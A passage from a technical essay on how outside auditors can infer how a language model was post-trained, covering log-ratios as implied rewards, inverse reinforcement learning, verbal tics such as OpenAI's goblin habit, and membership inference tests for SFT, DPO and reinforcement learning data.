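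In the invented debate case, comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO might show what subjects the 200,000 pairs covered and the style of the preferred responses. That could reveal that the developer had misreported either one, but it could not rule out any of the three rival explanations, because they all involve the same pairs.

The auditor also shouldn't expect to find words about debates, because the assistant never saw the arguments. But the kind of response that won could differ between the two sets of labels. If debate judges favored answers with checkable sources and the reward model gave higher scores to long ones, the labels would push the assistant toward different words, and a logit comparison might detect the difference.

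The retrained models suggested earlier, one for each rival, would serve as controls here, much as in the backdoor study by Petrowitsch and colleagues. Comparing the released assistant with a control would largely cancel out the subject matter they share. None of the studies above tried this on models that differ only in who judged their training data.

A trained describer would need examples of many models post-trained under known oversight methods. Goel and colleagues' adapters failed on a type of change absent from their training, so a describer trained on hidden topics would probably not recognize the effect of a judge. Shenoy and colleagues needed nearly 600 fine-tuned models, and labeling data through debate takes a lot of resources even for one model.

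## Inferring the reward from the model's choices

Training that rewards some responses over others makes the rewarded ones more probable, so the change in a response's probability gives information about its reward. This change can be informative even when the geometry of the weight change is not. In Altaf's swapped-label experiment, the two models had similar weight changes but ranked unseen pairs differently. An auditor with a model and its base can measure such rankings for any set of responses and, under one common training objective, convert them into differences in reward.

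### The log-ratio as a reward

Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the average log-ratio over the responses that the trained model writes. For a prompt *x*, let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the starting model's probability of response *y*, π(*y*|*x*) the trained model's, and *r*(*x*,*y*) the reward. Training then maximizes

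Σ π(*y*|*x*)·*r*(*x*,*y*) − β·Σ π(*y*|*x*)·ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires *r*(*x*,*y*) − β·ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] to be the same for every response, which gives

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms,

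ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] = *r*(*x*,*y*)/β − ln *Z*(*x*)

The log-ratio is therefore the reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, and β = 1.

| Answer | π₀ | Reward | π₀·exp(reward) | π | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
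| Detailed | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The products in the fourth column add up to *Z* = 2.793, so ln *Z* is 1.027. An auditor who knows only π₀ and π can compute the log-ratios in the last column and subtract one from another to get the differences in reward. The detailed answer's log-ratio is 1 higher than the polite answer's, which is 1 higher than the curt answer's.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the identity by using the log-ratio between a small model's versions before and after alignment as the reward for training a stronger model.

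DPO builds the same identity into its loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumed that a judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). They then replaced each reward with β times the log-ratio. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. For a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*, the loss is

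−ln σ(β·ln[π(*y_w*|*x*)/π₀(*y_w*|*x*)] − β·ln[π(*y_l*|*x*)/π₀(*y_l*|*x*)])

If a judge picks the detailed answer over the polite one 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by ln(0.73/0.27)/β, which is about 1 at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 0.1. DPO thus fits the quantity the auditor computes, without an explicit reward. But many datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, and the size of the gap depends partly on how long the developer trained.

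### What the log-ratio leaves undetermined

Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 would produce exactly the same model as the rewards in the table, so the auditor can't recover the scale of the reward unless the developer discloses β. The auditor also can't recover the constant for each prompt, because adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies *Z* by e⁵ and leaves π unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. If responses to two different prompts have different log-ratios, the one with the higher log-ratio therefore didn't necessarily earn a higher reward.

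An auditor also can't reliably infer the reward for responses that neither model produces. An auditor limited to outputs would never see them. An auditor with the weights could compute a log-ratio for any text, but if training never scored similar text, the log-ratio mostly reflects side effects of training on other responses.

The identity also describes the optimum of one objective, and real training may stop before reaching that optimum or use a different objective. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 had no KL penalty. Without that penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the log-ratios in the released model depend heavily on when the developers stopped training.

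The log-ratio between a finished assistant and its pretrained model is the sum of the log-ratios for SFT, DPO and every other stage, so an auditor who read the total as a reward would mistake behavior the model learned by imitation during SFT for behavior that a reward favored.

A more basic limit is that any two models have a log-ratio, whether or not training used a reward. If a developer had used SFT on suitable examples to raise the detailed answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.529 and lower the others to match the table, the auditor would recover the same "rewards". Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) derive a reward from demonstrations alone in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They train a small classifier to separate the demonstrations from the model's own responses, using a few features of each response, and use its output as a reward for further training. A recovered reward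 would therefore explain the model's behavior, but the developer may not have used it.

### The same ranking from best-of-N

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The developer can then train the model to produce the winners directly. To win, a response must be one of the N draws and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If *F*(*r*) is the cumulative distribution of reward under π₀, meaning the share of the starting model's responses that score *r* or less, then

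π(*y*|*x*) ≈ N·*F*(*r*)^(N−1)·π₀(*y*|*x*)

ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] ≈ ln N + (N − 1)·ln *F*(*r*)

*F* never decreases as the reward rises, so this log-ratio ranks responses in the same order as the reward. The gaps between log-ratios differ from the gaps between rewards, as the values for N = 4 show.

| Share of π₀'s responses scoring no higher | Log-ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | −5.52 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
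| 90% | 1.07 |
| 99% | 1.36 |

Best-of-N sharply separates bad responses from mediocre ones but barely distinguishes good ones from excellent ones. It also ignores the size of the rewards, because any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the result unchanged, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. If the detailed answer in the earlier example had a reward of 100 instead of 2, best-of-N would produce the same model, while training with a KL penalty at β = 1 would give that answer almost all of the probability.

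The formula assumes that each response is rare enough for the model not to write it twice in N tries. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability as *F*(*r*)^N minus the Nth power of the share of responses that score strictly lower. For the three answers and N = 4, this gives probabilities of 0.063, 0.347 and 0.590, and log-ratios of −2.08, 0.15 and 1.08. The log-ratios rank the answers correctly, but an auditor who assumed a KL penalty with β = 1 would estimate reward gaps of 2.23 and 0.94 when both are 1.

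Telling best-of-N apart from reinforcement learning would require knowing the reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, proved that best-of-N is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/(N − 1) and a reward that is essentially ln *F*(*r*). Any log-ratios that best-of-N can produce could therefore also come from reinforcement learning on a rescaled reward. In some settings, the two methods produce nearly the same model even with the same reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that they converge as responses get longer if N grows exponentially with response length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, an approximate β for best-of-N that shrinks as N grows.

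An auditor can still check a developer's claim about N, because best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as probable. For N = 16, the largest possible log-ratio is ln 16, or 2.77, so a reliable log-ratio of 4 would show that something else had happened. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence can't exceed ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. Other researchers had often used this expression as the exact divergence, but it is an upper bound, so solving it for N gives only a lower bound on N. The result also doesn't show how many rounds of training there were, since Sessa and colleagues note that best-of-4 applied to the results of best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16.

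A developer can also aim at the same target with ordinary SFT, by fine-tuning on the winning responses. According to Beirami and colleagues, Llama 2's developers did this with best-of-N responses. When Amini and colleagues tried it on a small model that writes movie reviews, it gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence, so the algorithm affected how closely the model approached the target. The ranking alone would not reveal whether the developer had used SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

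### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers developed largely for robotics and control. For language models, it usually means training a separate scoring function to explain why a model's outputs differ from its base model's. The function can then score responses that neither model wrote, though those scores may be wrong.

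Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a toxicity classifier as a known reward and used it to make the models less toxic by reinforcement learning. They then froze a base model's layers and trained one linear layer on top to score non-toxic text above toxic text, penalizing misranked pairs more heavily. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

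These figures probably overstate what an auditor could learn. The researchers had sorted the training text into toxic and non-toxic, so the method was given the distinction it was supposed to infer. Reinforcement learning also hardly changed the larger model, whose rate of toxic output on one benchmark fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Most of the 89% accuracy may therefore have come from the sorted text rather than the model's behavior.

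The experiment also showed that different rewards can fit the same behavior. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 training passes. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well but assigned very different scores, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards. A wide distribution means that many rewards are consistent with the behavior. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tries to narrow the range by focusing on pairs that the recovered reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. This method outperformed earlier ones at recovering the reward of models trained to be less toxic.

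A contrastive method removes the need to sort the text. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, need only samples from the two models, with no access to probabilities or training logs:

1. For each prompt, the auditor samples one response from the trained model and four from the base model.
2. A reward network scores all five.
3. The auditor exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum over all five, which gives the network's probability that each response came from the trained model.
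4. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the right one.

The three-answer example shows why this recovers the log-ratio. Suppose an auditor draws one answer from each model and gets a curt one and a detailed one. The probability that the trained model wrote the detailed answer and the other model wrote the curt one is proportional to 0.529 × 0.5 = 0.265. The probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.179 × 0.2 = 0.036. The odds are 7.4 to 1, or e², so the scores must differ by 2, which is the true reward difference. The constant for each prompt stays undetermined here too.

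Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each of five known reward models and then tried to recover them from 50,000 sets of samples. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84–88% of cases. With only 5,000 sets, the best correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79. An error rate of 12–16% is large for an auditor of the invented debate case, where the reward model disagreed with the debate judges on only 20% of pairs.

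The researchers also trained a new model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Measured by KL divergence, however, this training closed only about half of the gap between the base model and the original in one comparison, reducing it from 0.046 to 0.024. SFT on the original's outputs barely reduced the gap, to 0.044. DPO, with the original's outputs as the preferred responses, reduced it to 0.018 but yielded no separate reward to inspect.

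Beigi and colleagues broke down the recovered reward with a sparse autoencoder to see what it favored. When the true reward favored long answers, they found 22 suspicious features in four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The search needed perhaps 100 to 500 examples known to exploit the reward, so an auditor must already suspect a particular flaw. All five tests also began from the exact model used to start the reinforcement learning, which outsiders often lack.

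If we infer a model's values without comparing it to its base model, we may attribute values to post-training that were already in the base. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*) asked models what a speaker would say in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight a model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing to have a particular balance of the two. They repeated these estimates throughout training for all eight combinations of two base models, two feedback datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

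### Behavioral traces of preference optimization

By the log-ratio identity, preference optimization should turn judges' slight preferences into strong habits in the model. If judges choose one of two versions of an answer 52.4% of the time, the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that version over the other by 2.6. A smaller β amplifies the preference further. This amplification could explain several familiar traits of assistants, but SFT produces some of them too.

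*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) trained models toward one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism. It used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1. Under all three methods, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer by default, even on topics missing from the training data. They also became worse at taking the other side when asked, mainly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched it. With SFT, the default shifted almost completely within a small part of the first epoch. A narrow default is thus good evidence of one-sided training but does little to identify the algorithm.

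Reduced diversity is just as ambiguous. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three Olmo 3 lineages through post-training. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
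|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | −7% | 93% |

In the Think lineage, SFT on data mostly from two teacher models caused nearly all of the loss of diversity. DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, but Instruct's SFT, which started from the Think SFT model and used more varied data, had already restored some of what was lost. Some of the loss is also improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the loss remained on a test of instruction-following and 38% on short programming problems.

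Comparing methods applied to the same SFT model reduces some of this confusion. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to a single SFT version of LLaMA 7B in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. These methods generally reduced diversity below the SFT level on one measure of meaning, but an average of three measures showed little difference. An auditor who relied on the average could miss this reduction.

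Favored words may be easier to spot. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context calls for. Counting words isn't enough to identify a tic under this definition, and the review recommends comparing a model's text with text written for similar purposes and readers.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) made such a comparison by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned model used it 51.4 times, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is unstable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The overall pattern is more convincing. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly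 more than the base model, 813 were also more common in the tuned model's text than in the real abstracts.

To check whether preferences could cause this, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subjects, one with many of the favored words and one with few. They asked people to choose between the versions, recruiting mostly in Africa, where companies often find raters. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of about 4,000 choices went to the version with more of the favored words, which is the slight preference in the calculation above. The result shows that raters could have favored these words, but the tuned Llama had also been through SFT, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the stages.

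### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a reward producing a verbal habit comes from OpenAI, which had data that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, the company checked the model's verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

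After GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious, OpenAI looked at where it occurred. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. An internet fad would probably have spread more evenly across the personalities.

These shares came from ChatGPT's traffic, so outsiders couldn't have calculated them. But they could have found a similar pattern by sending the same prompts to successive models with each personality. That would have linked the goblins to the Nerdy personality without explaining the link. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, so the instructions alone might have produced the goblins.

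OpenAI used internal data to find a cause in training. Codex, its coding agent, compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI also found that, during training, the words became more common by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to samples with it. Many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data also contained the words, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning made the words more common, and that using the models' own outputs as SFT data then reinforced the habit.

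The reward scores are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favored creature metaphors, since the comparison kept the task fixed. It is less certain how much each part of the feedback loop contributed. OpenAI responded by retiring the personality, removing the reward and filtering the training data, and the published account includes no run that changed only one of these.

GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, the company told Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. An outsider who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found the habit but not the personality setting that pointed to its source. With the weights,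 the outsider could have used a log-ratio to show that training favored goblins, but not to separate the original reward from the SFT data that passed the habit on.

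## Testing whether particular data were used

An outsider can often think of a dataset that would explain a model's habit, but still has to find out whether the developer trained on that dataset. Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. It relies on small differences between the model's predictions on its training data and on similar text it was not trained on. The size of those differences depends mainly on which stage of post-training used the data and how much other data that stage included.

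### From a loss threshold to a calibrated score

The simplest test is to compute the model's loss on a text and classify the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold. Training lowers the loss on training examples, but usually by much less than the loss already varies between texts. Suppose a standard copyright notice has a loss of 0.8 if the model never trained on it and 0.7 if it did, while a page of chemistry notes has a loss of 3.1 without training and 2.8 with it. Any threshold high enough to flag the chemistry notes when the model trained on them would also flag the copyright notice when it didn't.

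Stronger tests compare the loss with what one would expect from a model that never saw the example. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in their paper on low false positive rates, estimates this from reference models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, describe its cheaper version for a classifier:

1. The auditor trains several reference models on similar data without the example.
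2. For each reference model, the auditor computes the score *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label.
3. The auditor finds the mean and standard deviation of these scores.
4. The auditor computes the same score for the suspect model and measures how many standard deviations it lies above the mean.

If the suspect model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its score is 2.2. With a reference mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that score is two standard deviations above the mean, and a model trained without the example would score at least that high about 2% of the time. If the reference mean were 2.0, the same score would be unremarkable.

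This method can require tens or hundreds of reference models, too many to be practical for a large language model. Rita and colleagues, who tested only image classifiers, avoid training reference models by running the suspect model on "neighbors", images that resemble the example but are not in the training data. The neighbors can't be too similar to the example, because a model that has memorized an image also gives high scores to near-copies of it.

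For language models, auditors usually subtract the score of a single reference model, such as the base model. Wu and Cao (2025) point out in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that the reference model's training data should barely overlap with the suspect's, which is hard to ensure. Other methods need only the suspect model. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, typically the lowest 20%, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few very surprising words. Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability for the mean and spread of the model's predictions at that position.

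### What each stage fits

All these scores assume that training made a particular text more probable. This is true of SFT, but DPO trains on the contrast between two responses, and reinforcement learning provides no target response. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* that each stage needs its own test.

| Stage | What the auditor tests | Effect of training | Matching score |
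|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a response | The response becomes more probable | Loss on the response |
| DPO | A prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one | The gap between the two responses widens | Difference between their probability ratios |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt | The model's own successful answers become more common | Change in success rate and in the probabilities of answers |

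*From Representation to Readout* (2026) showed how much this matters. Dai, Hu and colleagues put 64 competition mathematics problems into a training set of 640 and held out another 64. Qwen2 7B had solved each of these 128 problems in some but not all of 32 attempts, so GRPO had something to reinforce. They then applied the loss test to the problems' reference solutions.

| Model | AUC of the loss test |
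|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 0.661 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 |
| GRPO, same exposure as one pass | 0.493 |
| GRPO, same exposure as two passes | 0.494 |

GRPO raised accuracy on the training problems from 54.9% to 71.8%. It also raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56, almost equally for members and non-members. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not favor the wording of a member's solution.

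Success rates gave weak evidence of membership that the loss test did not detect. Accuracy on the 64 members rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the non-members fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The final gap of 8.2 points has a confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, and more than half of the gap's growth came from the fall in non-member accuracy, so the experiment is too small to show that the signal is reliable.

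### Preference pairs

Feng, Kasa and colleagues introduced the first membership test designed for preference data in 2024 and published it as *Exposing Privacy Gaps* in 2025. They divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. Their score is the preferred response's ratio minus the rejected response's ratio. The DPO loss decreases as a similar gap, between the two responses' log-ratios, widens.

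They tested the score on Mistral 7B with pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more votes as preferred. After DPO, the AUC was 0.93 for whole pairs, 0.80 for the preferred answers alone and 0.76 for the rejected ones alone. The SFT model, which had not yet been trained on the preferences, scored 0.55 on pairs. After PPO, the AUC was only 0.52, because PPO uses the pairs to train a reward model and never trains the language model on them directly. Using a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter version lowered the pair AUC only from 0.907 to 0.882.

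The test did much worse on film reviews, where the preferred response was the more positive one. The pair AUC was 0.56 for Mistral 7B and 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 model. Within the first fifth of a pass through the data, Mistral had learned to pick the positive review more than 90% of the time, so it didn't need to memorize individual pairs. It would therefore be harder to tell whether a given pair was in the training data when the judge followed a simple rule than when the judge's choices were hard to predict.

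Researchers still use Feng and colleagues' test to check methods for protecting private preference data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applied it to 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones. The AUC was close to chance when the model was trained on synthetic pairs generated from the private data instead of the data itself. That is good for privacy, but it also means a membership test could miss a developer who rewrote someone's pairs before training.

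An auditor also needs to define "used", because a training run may end before it reaches the whole dataset. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a preference pair as a member only if the run sampled that pair during its 100 DPO steps.

Even a perfect membership test could not settle the invented debate case, because only the source of the labels is in dispute. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to addressing that question. The tester compares how strongly the aligned model and a model that never saw the labels favor one response over the other, then uses the difference to guess which response the dataset marked as preferred. The test's score is the share of correct guesses. This tests the labels as well as the text, although a guess can also be correct because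 the model generalized from other pairs.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

With a prompt and no response to score, an auditor can look at how training changed the model's answers to that prompt. Liu and colleagues do this by comparing the released model with the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning:

1. The auditor samples eight answers to the prompt from each model.
2. A program checks the answers, which gives a success rate before training and another after it.
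3. For the trained model's answers, the auditor computes the average log-ratio and two related measures of how far the model's token probabilities have moved.
4. A classifier, trained on prompts whose membership the auditor already knows, combines these numbers into one score.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 508 mathematics prompts. The AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 after GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 after DAPO, a variant of GRPO. No loss-based method exceeded 0.65, even with answers sampled from the trained model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new method identified 7–15% of members and the others at most 1.6%. With so few prompts, one false positive would push the rate above 0.1%, so these figures give the share of members that scored above every non-member.

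The results depended heavily on how much the model had left to learn about a prompt.

| Prompts | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Both versions always right | 0.49–0.55 |
| Both versions always wrong | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

During GRPO, a model learns almost nothing from a prompt it has already mastered, so the auditor can't tell whether such a prompt was in the training set. Most false positives were also easy prompts, which the model had improved on by generalizing from other prompts.

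The conditions favored the auditor in other ways. A full training run made 60 passes through a small set of prompts, and the test performed near chance early in the run. A classifier trained on GRPO models did much worse on DAPO models, especially at low false positive rates, so an auditor would need to know the algorithm. The auditor also needs the earlier checkpoint and a way to check answers, so the test can't be used when the reward depends on a judge's preferences. Rewording the answers with another model cut the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.67 for an auditor who could see only the text.

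*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does not require an earlier checkpoint. It uses the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. The auditor asks for a solution to a problem and records the entropy at each token, then shows the model its own solution, asks for a different one, and records the entropy again. If the two entropy sequences are very similar, the model may have settled on one rewarded line of reasoning, which suggests that the problem was in its training set.

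The average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.64 for a DeepSeek mathematics model, compared with 0.42 to 0.59 for existing methods. Two of the four test sets were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The researchers had added half of each year's problems to the training data. With 15 problems in the training data and 15 outside it, the AUC from random guessing has a standard error of about 0.11, so the score of 0.72 on each edition is only about two standard errors above chance.

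### WildTrace and the effect of scale

The WildTrace benchmark tests these methods on a realistic amount of data. Zhang and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 7B with 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. For each stage, they drew 250 members and 250 held-out non-members from each of four tasks: mathematics, coding, instruction-following and question answering. For reinforcement learning, they counted a prompt as a member only if its sampled answers had received non-zero advantages.

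Min-K%++ was the best of the twelve methods, with an average AUC of 0.529. That average combines quite different stages, so the table gives Min-K%++'s average AUC over the four tasks at each stage. The text-only column is the average of the best AUC for each task among nine classifiers that did not use the model.

| Stage | Min-K%++ | Best text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.580 | 0.53 |
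| DPO | 0.516 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.491 | 0.52 |

With this many examples, each Min-K%++ figure has a standard error of about 0.013. The SFT result is therefore a weak but real signal, while the other two are within about one standard error of 0.5. Tao and colleagues' entropy test averaged 0.502 at the reinforcement learning stage. At a false positive rate of 5%, Min-K%++ flagged 8.1% of members on average, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.6.

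For the DPO stage, Zhang and colleagues scored each pair by its preferred response alone. On average, general-purpose scores did barely better than chance at both stages, and so did the two tests in WildTrace designed for reinforcement learning, one of them Tao and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues did not try contrasting the two responses in each pair, which worked for Feng and colleagues, or comparing answers before and after reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues did, so WildTrace does not show how well either method would work at this scale.

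The amount of training data explains much of the gap between WildTrace and earlier results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the SFT stage on smaller samples that included all the members, then ran Min-K% with and without the Olmo 3 base model as a reference.

| SFT examples | Min-K% alone | Min-K% minus the base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2.15 million | 0.54 | 0.56 |

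The 10,000-example run made five passes through the data and the full run made two, so repetition accounts for part of the difference. A larger dataset also has more later examples that can undo what the model learned from any one example. Dai and colleagues' AUC of 0.908 came from 640 examples, far fewer than any real SFT stage uses. At both smaller sizes, Qwen2.5 7B, an unrelated model, worked as well as Olmo's own base as the reference model, so an auditor who does not know a model's parent can still correct for the difficulty of the text.

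A test can score well without detecting membership if the non-members differ from the members in other ways. A perplexity test (perplexity is a rescaled loss) separated coding examples from question-answering examples with an AUC of 0.908 when the model had trained on neither, so it was detecting only the difference between code and questions. On the 10,000-example run, the same test scored 0.81 when both members and non-members were coding examples, and 0.98 when the non-members were question-answering examples.

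Setting the threshold is also difficult. On the same small model, six methods averaged 72% accuracy when the researchers chose the threshold using 50 known members and 50 known non-members from the same task. Accuracy was 67–69% with examples from other tasks and 60–64% with no known examples, and outsiders usually have none.

### Pooling many weak scores

An auditor usually cares about a whole file of data more than any one example, and combining many weak scores can give a strong result. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the members' mean is *d* standard deviations higher. The difference between two independent scores has √2 times the spread of one, so a random member outscores a random non-member with probability

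AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Since Φ(0.073) = 0.529, WildTrace's best average corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.10.

Now suppose that the auditor averages the scores of *n* members and *n* non-members. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so its expected size in standard errors is

*z* = *d*√(*n*/2)

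A *z* of 3, which chance would produce about once in 700 tries, requires *n* = 18/*d*², or about 1,700 members and as many non-members. That gives *z* = 3 only on average. To reach it nine times out of ten, the auditor needs about 3,500 of each. The requirement also varies a lot by stage:

| AUC | Separation *d* | Members needed for *z* = 3 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.580 (SFT) | 0.29 | 220 |
| 0.529 (all stages) | 0.10 | 1,700 |
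| 0.516 (DPO) | 0.06 | 5,600 |

The debate case involves 200,000 pairs, so an auditor seems to have more than enough data, even for DPO. Wu and Cao describe a method for testing a whole dataset. The auditor computes several membership scores for the suspect dataset and for data that the developer certainly didn't use, trains a classifier on part of both sets, and checks whether it separates the rest. They warn that irrelevant differences between the two sets can cause false positives.

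Pooling makes this problem worse because it amplifies any consistent difference between the groups. A text-only classifier with an AUC of 0.53, about the level in WildTrace, would reach *z* = 3 with about 1,600 examples per group without using the model. With 200,000 examples per group, an AUC of 0.503 is enough. If the non-members were slightly longer, or came from a different month or contractor, the result would look like decisive proof that the data were used in training.

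The scores are also correlated, because preference datasets often contain many pairs built from the same prompt template or the same few topics. If pairs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 between scores in the same group, the variance of the average would be 5.5 times as large, and the auditor would need about 9,400 members instead of 1,700.

The calculation therefore holds only if the non-members come from the same source as the members and differ from them only by chance. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee this because they set the non-members aside before training. An outside auditor can't, so ordinary membership tests can't prove that a developer used a dataset, although canaries can avoid this problem. A developer trying to confirm its own claim might provide pairs it didn't train on, but it may have excluded them for a reason, such as low quality or disagreement among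 the judges.

### Estimating proportions from the weights

An auditor may not need to identify examples at all. If a developer says that a fifth of its training data was medical, it would be enough to estimate that share. Wu and Cao call attempts to infer such overall statistics property inference. *WARP* attempts this for a fine-tuned model using its weights, its base model's weights and a small sample of each kind of data that might have been in the mixture:

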